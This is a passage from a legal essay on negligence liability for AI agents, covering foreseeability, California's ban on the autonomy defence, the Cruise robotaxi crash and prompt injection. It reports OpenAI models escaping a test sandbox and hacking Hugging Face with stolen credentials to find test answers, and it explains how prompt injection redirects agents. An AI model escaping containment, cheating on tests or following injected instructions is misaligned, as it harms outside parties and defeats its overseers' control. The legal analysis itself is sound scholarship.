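One of his objections is that an agent may do harm outside its "job". For example, an agent sent online to buy party supplies might defraud a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Another objection is that the rule would make liability depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a user tells one chatbot that she is suicidal and a week later asks another chatbot on the same website about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot never received the warning, so it was not "negligent", and the company would owe less than if she had returned to the first. But the sensible question is whether the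 company should have noticed the danger and acted on it. It is also hard to define a careful AI system. If nearly all doctors come to rely on one diagnostic model, a court that compares the model's error rate with the doctors' will be comparing the model with itself.

The companies can hope to escape liability only by comparing the agent to a free person. Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a stranger's deliberate wrong normally frees the careless party who gave him the opportunity. But the rule makes most sense when the stranger can be held responsible for what he did. Even a human's wrongdoing does not always free the party that put him in a position to do harm. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim pursue a claim against an investment bank for careless supervision, because the bank knew or should have known that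 its employee was likely to commit fraud.

The tort scholar Sandy Steel has pointed out that treating an AI system as an intervening agent would reward companies for using one. A cold-store operator that employs a night engineer pays for the customer's loss if he carelessly switches off the cooling. If it replaced him with an AI agent, and the law treated the agent's decisions like a free person's, the operator would save his wages and avoid paying for such mistakes, and the customer would bear the loss.

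### How exactly must anyone have foreseen it?

Whether the agent's decision was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Few people would have predicted that the agent would switch off the cooling at night in response to a change in tariffs, but anyone could have predicted that an agent in charge of the cooling might let goods spoil. Both descriptions are accurate, and the customer will use the general one while the developer uses the specific one.

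Courts usually prefer the general description when deciding whether the defendant was careless. Abungu takes an example from the law professor W. Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed people to the same dangers, although the second will owe far more. No state requires a claimant to show that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury in order to prove carelessness.

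Courts look more closely at what happened when they consider proximate cause. Connecticut's courts ask whether the harm was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, but a claim can still fail if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. Courts have accepted some very odd chains of events, though. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

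Maarten Herbosch, who has written on the liability of AI agents, would keep this approach. As Abungu summarises him, developers or users can be liable if a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen the category of harm, and AI's unpredictability means negligence law should be adjusted but not overhauled. Gabriel Weil similarly urges courts to ask whether the general risk was foreseeable. Other scholars warn that judges may reach opposite results on the same AI accident because they can describe it differently without either description being wrong.

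Abungu thinks the greater danger for victims lies earlier, in the question of duty, because a judge decides it and can end the case before a jury hears any evidence. States differ widely in how they decide duty. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability. Oregon in effect presumes a duty, and Iowa and Nebraska presume one unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York looks closely at the facts of each case. In a 2011 survey, Cardi found that most courts examined each claimant's particular injury or risk.

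Abungu would leave the law alone where it already favours claimants. In states such as Iowa, only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, should defeat a duty. In states such as New York, Abungu argues that judges should accept as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. Juries would still examine the facts in detail when deciding carelessness and proximate cause.

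He illustrates the change with a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies waiting for surgery. In a New York-style court, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and it might win before trial. Under the proposal, the case goes on because the death is a personal injury from a malfunction, but the developer can still show that it tested the agent carefully.

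The proposal would not help the owner of the spoiled medicines. It covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The owner would have to rely on the ordinary rules, which are fairly generous when property is physically damaged.

One objection to a broad view of foreseeability is that it has no limit. Everyone knows that AI agents sometimes do harmful things nobody expected, and if that were enough, every injury an agent caused would count as foreseeable to its developer. Dilan Esper and the law professor Gregory Keating add that liability for harms nobody could foresee will not make anyone more careful. Abungu partly agrees, but answers that liability may still help victims and push developers towards systems that are easier to inspect.

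The risk test sets a better limit because it ties the description of the harm to the precaution the defendant failed to take. The deployer is responsible for spoiled goods because it failed to require confirmation, however strange the agent's reasoning was. A driver hurt by following the agent's bad directions to the store would have to show some other carelessness, such as a failure to check the directions.

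### The user who could not see what the agents were doing

People who use agents may have even more reason than the companies that build them to say that an agent's actions surprised them. An agent can, without telling the user, launch other agents to do parts of its task. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on trends in the renewable energy market. CreatorBot launches several "ScraperBots", which copy large amounts of copyrighted material.

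Mukherjee and Chang look for the people at fault by examining how the agent works. They treat the goals it pursues as evidence of intention, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. They then draw a diagram of the people, companies and agents involved, with arrows for what each did to the next, and mark each arrow heavy, moderate or light according to how much it matters to liability.

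In the example, the developer rewarded fast data collection over legal compliance, its own tests had shown that the system tended to infringe copyright, and its main safeguard was a simple list of blocked sites. The developer therefore bears much of the responsibility. The user bears little, because he made an innocent request, and even less if the system never told him about the ScraperBots, since the developer's design then "structurally guaranteed" his ignorance. The developer could not claim that his failure to step in was a superseding cause, because its own design made that failure predictable. Nor could it blame CreatorBot, whose conduct was the danger the developer had created.

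Lior had earlier proposed treating accidents as networks of connected parties. Mukherjee and Chang reply that such a network can show that an AI system caused a harm, but not which human choices made it behave as it did. Their own method directs attention to those choices but does not measure them, because a judge or jury still has to decide how much weight to give each arrow in the diagram, and the incriminating test results in the example are invented.

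### What California's statute forbids

California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) announced the signing of Krell's bill, AB 316, on 13 October 2025. Krell linked the bill to cases in which, she said, AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

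The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared courts might read it as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Legislators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify this, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records. The final text lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence (a reason they are not liable even if the claimant's allegations are true). It specifically allows evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and evidence of others' fault.

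In the cold store example, neither company could defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The deployer could still argue that a reasonable company would not have required confirmation, that the customer ignored the alarm or, in the original version, that the saboteur forged the message. The customer must still prove every part of the claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the bill would not make claimants' cases easier to prove.

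Cases will be difficult when a company recasts the barred defence as a permitted one by arguing that the agent behaved so strangely that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The statute allows the company to offer evidence about foreseeability, but a judge who accepted this argument because the agent caused the harm in an unusual way would come close to allowing the defence that the legislature abolished. Courts can avoid this by asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, regardless of how the agent caused it.

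### When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during internal testing, its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts a large online collection of AI models and data. According to The Record, the models included an unreleased system that ran without the standard safety filters. The models escaped from the sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep tests away from the outside world, by exploiting a flaw in software that handled requests for code packages.

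The agent then identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the test it was taking. It broke in using what OpenAI described as stolen credentials and a second flaw that was previously unknown. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) concluded that models are becoming better at complex hacking, particularly once developers remove the safeguards that restrict it.

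The autonomy defence fails the risk test in this case, even though the facts favour it about as much as a developer could hope. The models found the route themselves, and few people would have guessed that a system would cheat in a test by breaking into the computers of a company that might hold the answers. But developers test models in a sandbox to keep them from harming outsiders, and an intrusion into an outsider's computers is one of the harms that a weak sandbox makes more likely. Removing the filters made that risk easier to foresee.

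If Hugging Face sued in a California court, section 1714.46 would also prevent OpenAI from blaming the models' autonomy. OpenAI could still argue that its sandbox was reasonable by the standards of the time, or point to whoever was responsible for the flawed software or to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that there was no malice, but this would help OpenAI little because negligence does not require malice.

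The bigger obstacle for Hugging Face would be the type of loss it suffered. Ramakrishnan describes a nearly identical hypothetical case, in which a model repeatedly enters someone's database without destroying data, and the owner spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself. A person who did this might break a federal law against computer hacking, but tort law currently gives the owner no remedy because nothing tangible was damaged. So if Hugging Face's only costs were investigation and repair, a defendant would not need the autonomy defence.

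The two companies have publicly treated each other as partners. Delangue praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the breach, and OpenAI promised to support a joint investigation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations could lead to penalties but would not compensate Hugging Face. The incident also prompted new bills.

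### When an AI system does what would be a crime in a person

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that would bear directly on an incident like this. One is a duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would allow claims for some losses that negligence law does not now cover, such as money lost to a fraudulent sales agent. In a case like the Hugging Face one, a court would have to borrow the standard from the federal hacking statute and extend the duty to internal testing as well as release.

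He supports this duty by pointing to the promises that leading developers have made to governments to guard against such behaviour, and to *Moore*, where the bank owed a duty to the fraud victim because it knew of its employee's tendencies. Tests have already shown that advanced models sometimes deceive people, so developers have had a similar warning.

His other proposal, a malfunction doctrine, concerns proof. Normally a claimant must produce evidence of what the developer did wrong, which may require expert witnesses and a long search through internal documents. Under the doctrine, a claimant would only have to show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way for the case to go to the jury, which could then find the developer careless without further evidence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

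The idea has precedents. In many states, a claimant can show that a product was defective by proving that it plainly malfunctioned. Negligence law has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless. An older version of that rule depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this test suits AI models poorly, because control is a poor indicator of whether a developer was careless.

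He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the system acted much as a person would, in a way that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it. Or it could ask whether the system violated a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would meet both definitions, as would one that endorses a psychotic user's delusion about his mother and so leads him to kill her.

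Under this doctrine, the companies' argument that the agent acted autonomously would work against them. The more closely an agent's conduct resembles a human crime, as breaking into a company with stolen credentials does, the more easily a plaintiff could reach a jury. The agent that switched off the cooling to save electricity did nothing like a crime, but it violated the obvious expectation that refrigerated stores stay cold. The case is harder when a saboteur has fooled the agent, because a careful human might have believed the same message.

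The proposal would help claimants most where experts are scarce. Ramakrishnan notes that many people who understand advanced models used to work for the companies that build them and may still own shares in those companies. Independent testers depend on the same companies for access, so claimants may struggle to find anyone willing to testify.

Misbehaviour is weaker evidence of carelessness for AI systems than for ordinary products, however. A bottle that explodes in a shopper's hand suggests a mistake in the factory because careful manufacturers rarely produce such bottles. Nobody yet knows how to build capable agents that never misbehave, so even a careful developer may have serious incidents. Under the weaker version of the doctrine, the jury may still decide for the developer after hearing how it tested and contained the system. The stronger version would sometimes hold a careful developer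 liable because it could not prove that it had been careful.

Ramakrishnan warns that any form of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own systems, which outsiders often cannot discover without the developers' help. His doctrine does not remove that problem, because under it OpenAI's announcement of 21 July would have supplied much of the evidence that Hugging Face needed to put its case before a jury.

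## Does someone else's earlier wrong excuse the people behind the AI system?

A company that cannot blame its AI system's autonomy may still blame whoever did wrong before the system acted. In the cold-store example, the deployer and the developer would both say the saboteur started the trouble. Superseding cause does not help them, because an act can supersede only earlier conduct. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Wagner, 2026) relies on section 441 of the *Restatement (Second)*, which defines an intervening force as one that operates after the defendant's careless act. The forged message reached the agent before the agent cut the cooling, so it could not intervene between the shutdown and the loss.

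Only the party that went wrong first can use the doctrine of superseding cause. In a case before the South Dakota Supreme Court, the estate of a driver named Bennett faced a claim over a later accident at the scene of a crash. The estate argued that the state troopers managing the scene had failed to warn oncoming traffic, and that this failure superseded Bennett's carelessness. The troopers could not have made the same argument about Bennett, because his carelessness came first.

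Acting second can even leave a defendant worse off. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, describes a case in which a farmer's tractor broke a "road closed" sign, the township put it back in the wrong place, and an accident followed a month later. The court held that the township's careless repair superseded the farmer's carelessness, so the farmer was not liable.

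With AI systems, the order of the wrongs depends on which act the claimant complains about. Wagner treats a system's outputs as part of the conduct of the organisation that chose and configured it. On that view, the deployer itself switched off the cooling after the forgery. But if the customer complains that the deployer left out a confirmation step months earlier, the forgery came after the deployer's omission, and the deployer can plead superseding cause. That defence will probably fail under the risk test, because false instructions are one of the reasons to require confirmation.

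### What the later party can argue

When a self-driving car swerves round a haulier's unlit lorry and hits a cyclist, the car's operator can argue that it took reasonable care. The haulier's wrong matters here because it limited what even a careful driver could have done.

Kowert explains breach with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a confirmation step costs the cold store $500 a year. If the yearly chance of losing the $100,000 of medicines without it is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $100 and skipping the step is reasonable. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected loss is $2,000 and skipping it is careless. The rarer other people's misconduct is, the stronger the argument that leaving out the precaution was reasonable.

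The operator can also argue that the harm would have happened anyway. If the saboteur had cut the store's power a day earlier and the medicines had already spoiled, the agent's shutdown would have done no damage. Or the operator can argue that the harm can be divided and that the operator caused only part of it. This argument matters a great deal when several impacts injure one person, but it fails for the cold store, where the medicines spoiled once.

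Defendants sometimes argue that another person's act was the sole proximate cause. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction on this subject, an intervening cause destroys the causal connection between the defendant's negligence and the accident. But the phrase "sole proximate cause" adds little when the defendant acted second. If the defendant's own carelessness contributed to the harm, and the harm was among the risks of that carelessness, the earlier wrong was not the sole cause.

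Finally, the operator can ask for a smaller share of the fault, which is often its most realistic option. In one of Kowert's examples, a human driver swerves towards a driverless car for fun, to see how it will react, and the driverless car veers into an innocent motorist in the next lane. Kowert expects the other person's misconduct in such cases to reduce the developer's percentage of fault but not remove its liability.

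### The Cruise crash

Nearly all of these arguments come up in one real accident. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in the lane beside a Cruise taxi and propelled her into its path, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a September 2024 agreement between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The taxi braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) adds that she was in a crosswalk when the first car struck her and was still under the taxi when it finally stopped.

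According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the Cruise car moved off because its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. Cruise said a corrected version would have kept the car where it was.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. According to Luu's published notes on the law firm's report, the woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the other car's lane. The police cited both her and that car's driver, and concluded that the driver was "most at fault".

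Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from the investigation, counting from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

- 7.9 seconds before, she stepped into the crosswalk. The robotaxi was travelling towards her at about 5.5 mph.
- 5.3 seconds before, she left its lane. It had sped up to about 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived.
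- 4.8 seconds before, the predicted paths of the woman and the other car, a Nissan, were consistent with a collision. The software made no allowance for one.
- 2.9 seconds before, the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking.
- 0.78 seconds before, she entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking at that instant would have avoided her completely.
- 0.25 seconds before, the software sent braking and steering commands.
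- At zero, the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then ran over her.
- 1.78 seconds after, it stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph.
- 8.8 seconds after, it stopped for good with a rear tyre on her leg.

The manoeuvre might have continued for 100 feet if her body had not caused a wheel to spin, which the software treated as a fault. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

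These details come from consultants whom Cruise paid, so the findings against Cruise are the most persuasive. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Smith also objects to summarizing the crash as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, because that leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled.

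No court ruled on Cruise's liability to the woman. Mathews (2024), in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*, reported that she settled for between $8 million and $12 million. The driver who hit her first had not been caught when Koopman wrote in 2024, so in practice she could pursue only Cruise.

Cruise was fined for what it told officials, not for how its car drove. Its first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and it paid that agency $1.5 million. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, questioned Cruise's initial offer of $75,000. Cruise eventually paid $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it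 withheld information, according to Kachwala and Shepardson's *GM's Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024).

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, both because it considered the cars unsafe and because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the second movement.

### Which injuries did the robotaxi cause?

Quinn Emanuel's report said that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". The driver was therefore a factual cause of everything that followed, but Cruise could be one too.

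The woman was injured by the Nissan, by the robotaxi's impact and by the dragging. Cruise had no part in causing the injuries from the Nissan. The Nissan driver is probably liable for all three sets of injuries, like any careless driver whose victim is then hit by a second car. Physician's Weekly gives a medical example of the same rule. If a patient needs surgery because of one doctor's malpractice and then gets an infection from poor hygiene in the operating theatre, the first doctor is also liable for the infection.

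The driver's liability for the dragging does not excuse Cruise. A defendant who carelessly makes an existing injury worse is liable for the added harm. The DMV found that pulling over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". That leaves open whether the dragging did cause further injury, but Cruise's contractors saw a trail of blood and skin on the road, which is strong evidence that it did.

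Suppose her losses came to $10 million, of which doctors attributed $2 million to the Nissan, $3 million to the robotaxi's impact and $5 million to the dragging. Cruise would be liable for $5 million if it was careless only in pulling over, and for $8 million if it was also careless before the impact.

Three injuries within about twelve seconds may be impossible to separate so neatly. Under section 433B of the *Restatement (Second)*, when several defendants' wrongs combine to cause harm, a defendant who wants to be liable for only part of it has to prove how the harm divides. If Cruise could not prove that, it might be liable for the whole loss, subject to the rules on percentages of fault.

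### What care did Cruise owe at each moment?

Careful drivers do not assume that everyone else will be careful, since conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with someone else's mistake. Cruise was therefore not entitled to ignore the woman who crossed against the signal or the Nissan driver who failed to brake.

Koopman argues that the robotaxi's acceleration towards the pedestrian was inconsistent with California's road rules, which call for drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed. However, the statute also lets a driver take "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian. Cruise could point out that the car correctly predicted she would leave its lane in time. But by speeding up, the car also used up the room it would need if she came back.

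Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) answers in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that it is quite foreseeable that a collision will throw a pedestrian into another lane. More persuasively, Koopman adds that the woman might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the robotaxi's path to the pavement. Under the risk test, speeding up towards her was careless partly because she might reappear in front of the car, which she did, although nobody would have guessed how.

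Cruise's strongest argument concerns the last 0.78 seconds. Under the sudden-emergency rule, a court judges someone who must react at once to an unexpected danger by what a reasonable person would do in that emergency, not by what looks best in hindsight. Colorado's Supreme Court abolished the separate jury instruction on emergencies in 2013, but the ordinary standard of reasonable care also takes the circumstances into account.

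The rule can look like superseding cause. A trial judge in New Jersey cleared a driver after a gunman got into his vehicle and threatened his life, holding that the gunman's act superseded any negligence by the driver. According to the appeal opinion from the New Jersey Courts, the judge also found that the driver "did not do anything negligent" apart from that situation. The lack of negligence is the sounder reason, because the threat came before the crash.

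The emergency rule protects only a person's reaction to the emergency. Under section 296 of the *Restatement (Second)*, the person remains liable for carelessness that caused it. If the robotaxi should have slowed earlier, Cruise could not avoid liability by showing that the car responded as well as it could once the woman landed in front of it. The word "sudden" also fits software poorly, since Cruise's engineers decided how the car would respond to obstacles long before that evening.

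After the car stopped, Cruise could no longer use an emergency as an excuse. The car had asked Cruise's remote operators for help but pulled over without waiting for them. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed it to move promptly because of public anger over robotaxis that blocked traffic. Avoiding such blockages is a legitimate aim, but a few seconds' delay is justified when there may be a person under the car. Exponent itself conceded that "an alert and attentive human driver" would have known that there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

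The main argument on the other side is that such crashes are rare. Cruise estimated that this flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. But under Hand's formula, even a small probability of harm can justify a precaution as easy as waiting.

### A careful human or a careful machine?

Exponent defended the late braking by arguing that a human driver could not have reacted in time either, although a robot could have. This raises the question of whether the law should hold an automated driver to the standard of a careful human or to a higher one.

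In negligence law, section 289 of the *Restatement (Second)* requires a person with unusually good attention or perception to use it. Koopman notes that the industry argues its cars are safer because they have better sensors and faster reactions than any human. A company that uses this argument to put cars on the road is in a weak position to cite human limits when one hits somebody.

A higher standard could go too far by making a company liable whenever its machine could in theory have reacted sooner. The company would then pay for nearly every collision, as it would under strict liability. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable and that a car that brakes too readily will also brake for dangers that are not there. The fair test is therefore what a carefully designed system could have done, allowing for false alarms.

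Koopman's sharper criticism is that Exponent kept changing what it compared the car to. Exponent treated the car as a highly skilled robot when it sped up towards the pedestrian, as an immature robot when it lost track of her, and as an ordinary human when it braked late. A court should not accept these shifts. The standard of a careful human works best as a minimum at every moment, with a higher standard where the machine can do more. Cruise fails the human standard for dragging the pedestrian and perhaps for speeding up towards her, but the late braking is careless only by the higher standard.

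Regulators' evidence on how Cruise's cars responded to other people's mistakes does not settle whether the cars did better than human drivers. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians, counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these, about one in 220, ended in a collision, and three of the collisions caused injury. In all five, the car took evasive action but could not prevent the collision.

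These figures suggest that the cars usually avoided pedestrians. But Cruise itself identified the reports, NHTSA gave no matching figure for human drivers, and the count does not separate out conflicts caused by someone else's error. The recall changed only how the cars behaved after a collision, so it did not address whether they sped up towards people in crosswalks. NHTSA closed the case partly because Cruise had stopped doing business.

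### The donkey in the road

Cruise could also have blamed the woman, who had crossed against the signal. English judges dealt with a similar argument in *Davies v. Mann* (1842). An owner left his donkey on a public road with its legs tied, and a man driving a wagon at a "smartish" pace ran it over, according to H2O's *Davies v. Mann*. Despite the old rule on contributory negligence, the court held the wagon driver liable because he could have avoided the donkey with reasonable care, according to a passage that Alexi reproduces.

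American courts called this rule last clear chance. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 467* (1965) still made a careless victim lose the claim "except where the defendant has the last clear chance". Under those rules, the woman's best claim would have been for the dragging, because she was helpless beneath a stationary car and Cruise's software only had to leave it there. Her claim for the robotaxi's first impact would have been harder to win, because 0.78 seconds left little chance to avoid it.

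California abandoned the bar and the exception in 1975, when its Supreme Court adopted comparative fault, and most other states have made similar changes. A jury can now reduce the award to reflect the victim's carelessness without deciding who had the last chance to prevent the harm. Who had that chance still bears on how much fault a defendant deserves, and this tends to count against companies whose machines react last and fastest.

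### Striking back

Sometimes an AI system retaliates against a wrong. Suppose the cooling agent traces the forged message and wipes the computer that sent it. The law allows people to use reasonable force against a present threat to themselves or others, and more limited force to protect property. Neither privilege covers revenge, and both end when the danger does. An agent has no body to defend, so the deployer could at most claim defense of its store. But by the time the agent wipes the computer, the message has already caused its harm, and the computer may belong to an innocent person whose account the saboteur had taken over.

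Using a machine does not give people the right to do what they could not lawfully do in person. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at intruders in their empty farmhouse, even though the man it wounded had broken in to steal. The couple could not lawfully have shot him for stealing a few old bottles if they had been there.

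An AI system's mistake about whether someone has done wrong is even harder to excuse. Kowert imagines a robot butler that learns from its racist owner and attacks a black delivery driver because it classifies him as a burglar. Self-defence can excuse a mistaken belief in danger, but only if the belief is reasonable, and here the owner's teaching produced the mistake.

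## Who is liable when someone tricks an AI agent or orders it to do harm?

Unlike the hit-and-run driver in San Francisco, who did not set out to use the Cruise taxi to hurt anyone, a criminal may use an AI system to cause harm on purpose. The criminal can deceive the system from outside, as the saboteur does in the cold-store example, or become its user and tell it what to do. Either way the criminal is liable, but often cannot be made to pay. It is less clear when the developer or the deployer must pay for failing to stop someone else's deliberate crime.

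### How an outsider tricks an agent

The language model at the core of most AI agents receives the deployer's rules, the user's request and any emails or web pages the agent opens as a single stream of text. It has no dependable way to tell instructions it should follow from text it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this weakness by putting an instruction in something the agent will read, and the agent may carry it out with whatever powers its deployer has given it.

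Older software had a similar flaw. Attackers typed commands into website forms, and the websites passed them to their databases. Programmers largely fixed this by keeping commands separate from data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this kind of fix may never fully work for language models, because they do not separate commands from data internally.

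How often attempts to trick an agent succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests against an attacker that adapted its attempts. In a coding setting, none succeeded in 200 tries. When the model worked a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 tries, the figure rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these figures may overstate how easily the best current agents can be tricked.

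If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 tries would almost always succeed. The lower result suggests that attacks never worked on some tasks and worked quickly on others. A court should be wary of a single success rate for a model, and should ask how the agent performed at work like the defendant's.

### When must a company guard against someone else's crime?

The *Restatement (Second)* accepts in section 302B that exposing someone to another person's crime can itself be negligent. Courts have worked out the limits of this rule in cases about keys, guns, hallways and stolen data.

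Judges can be reluctant to hold people liable for making someone else's wrongdoing possible. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who left her key in her car was not liable when a thief took the car and injured someone by driving badly. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held the owners of an unlocked bulldozer liable. Some young men had started it after drinking, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it crashed through a house. Leaving the bulldozer unlocked was riskier because someone who takes a bulldozer for fun probably cannot control it, whereas most car thieves can drive.

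An agent that controls a cold store is somewhat like the bulldozer, because anyone who takes it over can immediately do serious damage. The comparison is weaker for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

A supplier's liability can also depend on what it knows about the person it deals with. Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second)*, on negligent entrustment, someone who hands over a thing is liable if he has reason to know that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court applied this rule to a shop that had sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The rule is of little help to the cold store's customer, since neither company handed the agent to the saboteur, but it matters a great deal when the wrongdoer is a user.

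Cases about buildings are closer to the saboteur's case. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord had removed the doorman from an apartment block while robberies and assaults there were increasing, and an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway. A federal appeals court held that the landlord owed her protection, partly because only the landlord could secure the shared hallways. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the California Supreme Court was less willing to impose a duty, holding that a shopping centre need not hire security guards unless violent crime is highly foreseeable, which will usually require earlier, similar crimes on the premises. Guards are expensive, but a confirmation step for an AI agent costs about as much as a lock, so a court that followed *Ann M.* could require one on much weaker evidence of danger.

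The cold store is in an even weaker position because it took possession of the customer's goods. A warehouse must take reasonable care of what it stores, including care against thieves and vandals. In many states, a customer who proves that it delivered sound goods and got ruined ones back has a preliminary case, and the warehouse must then explain what happened.

Data is the most disputed category. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of them to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data it had collected, that the hackers' crime did not cancel this duty, and that the claim could proceed even though the employees had lost only money. Other claimants do worse. A federal judge in California permanently dismissed a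 proposed class action accusing the crypto exchange OKCoin of enabling thieves, ruling that alleging missing safeguards did not show that the company was liable, according to Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit*.

Claimants in these cases tend to win when the defendant held the thing that needed guarding and had reason to expect criminals. The deployer of the cooling agent fits that description well. The developer may never have touched the goods, which makes it more like the seller of a car. But many developers run their models on their own servers and see every request, so, unlike a car dealer, they have not given up control.

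### What the published warnings change

A company that connected an agent to its equipment in 2022 might have said that it had never heard of prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison named in September of that year. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has since ranked it first among the risks for applications built on language models. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

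Such warnings make the crime foreseeable, which weakens any superseding-cause defence under section 449 and helps to show breach under Hand's formula. Suppose again that a confirmation step costs $500 a year. If a forged message would work 17.8% of the time, each attempt causes an expected loss of $17,800 on the $100,000 of medicines, so the step pays for itself if a saboteur tries more than about once in 36 years. If better training cut the success rate to 1%, the expected loss would fall to $1,000, and the step would pay for itself only if someone tried more than once every two years.

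The calculation also depends on how often someone will attack a particular cold store, but developers' tests measure only how often an attack works once someone makes it. A customer would have to prove the likelihood of an attack from the value of the goods, earlier incidents or attacks on similar businesses. A determined saboteur can also send many messages, so the success rate for a single try understates the risk.

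The warnings can both help and hurt the developer. The developer can argue that releasing a language model that an outsider could deceive was not careless in itself, because nobody knows how to build one that is immune. But the more firmly it maintains that the problem has no complete solution, the harder it becomes to defend selling an agent that can take irreversible steps based on an email. In product law, a warning does not generally excuse a maker who could cheaply have adopted a safer design. A developer that knows how customers use its agent could therefore be careless for leaving out an approval setting, even if the manual describes the danger accurately.

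### The cold store with and without an approval step

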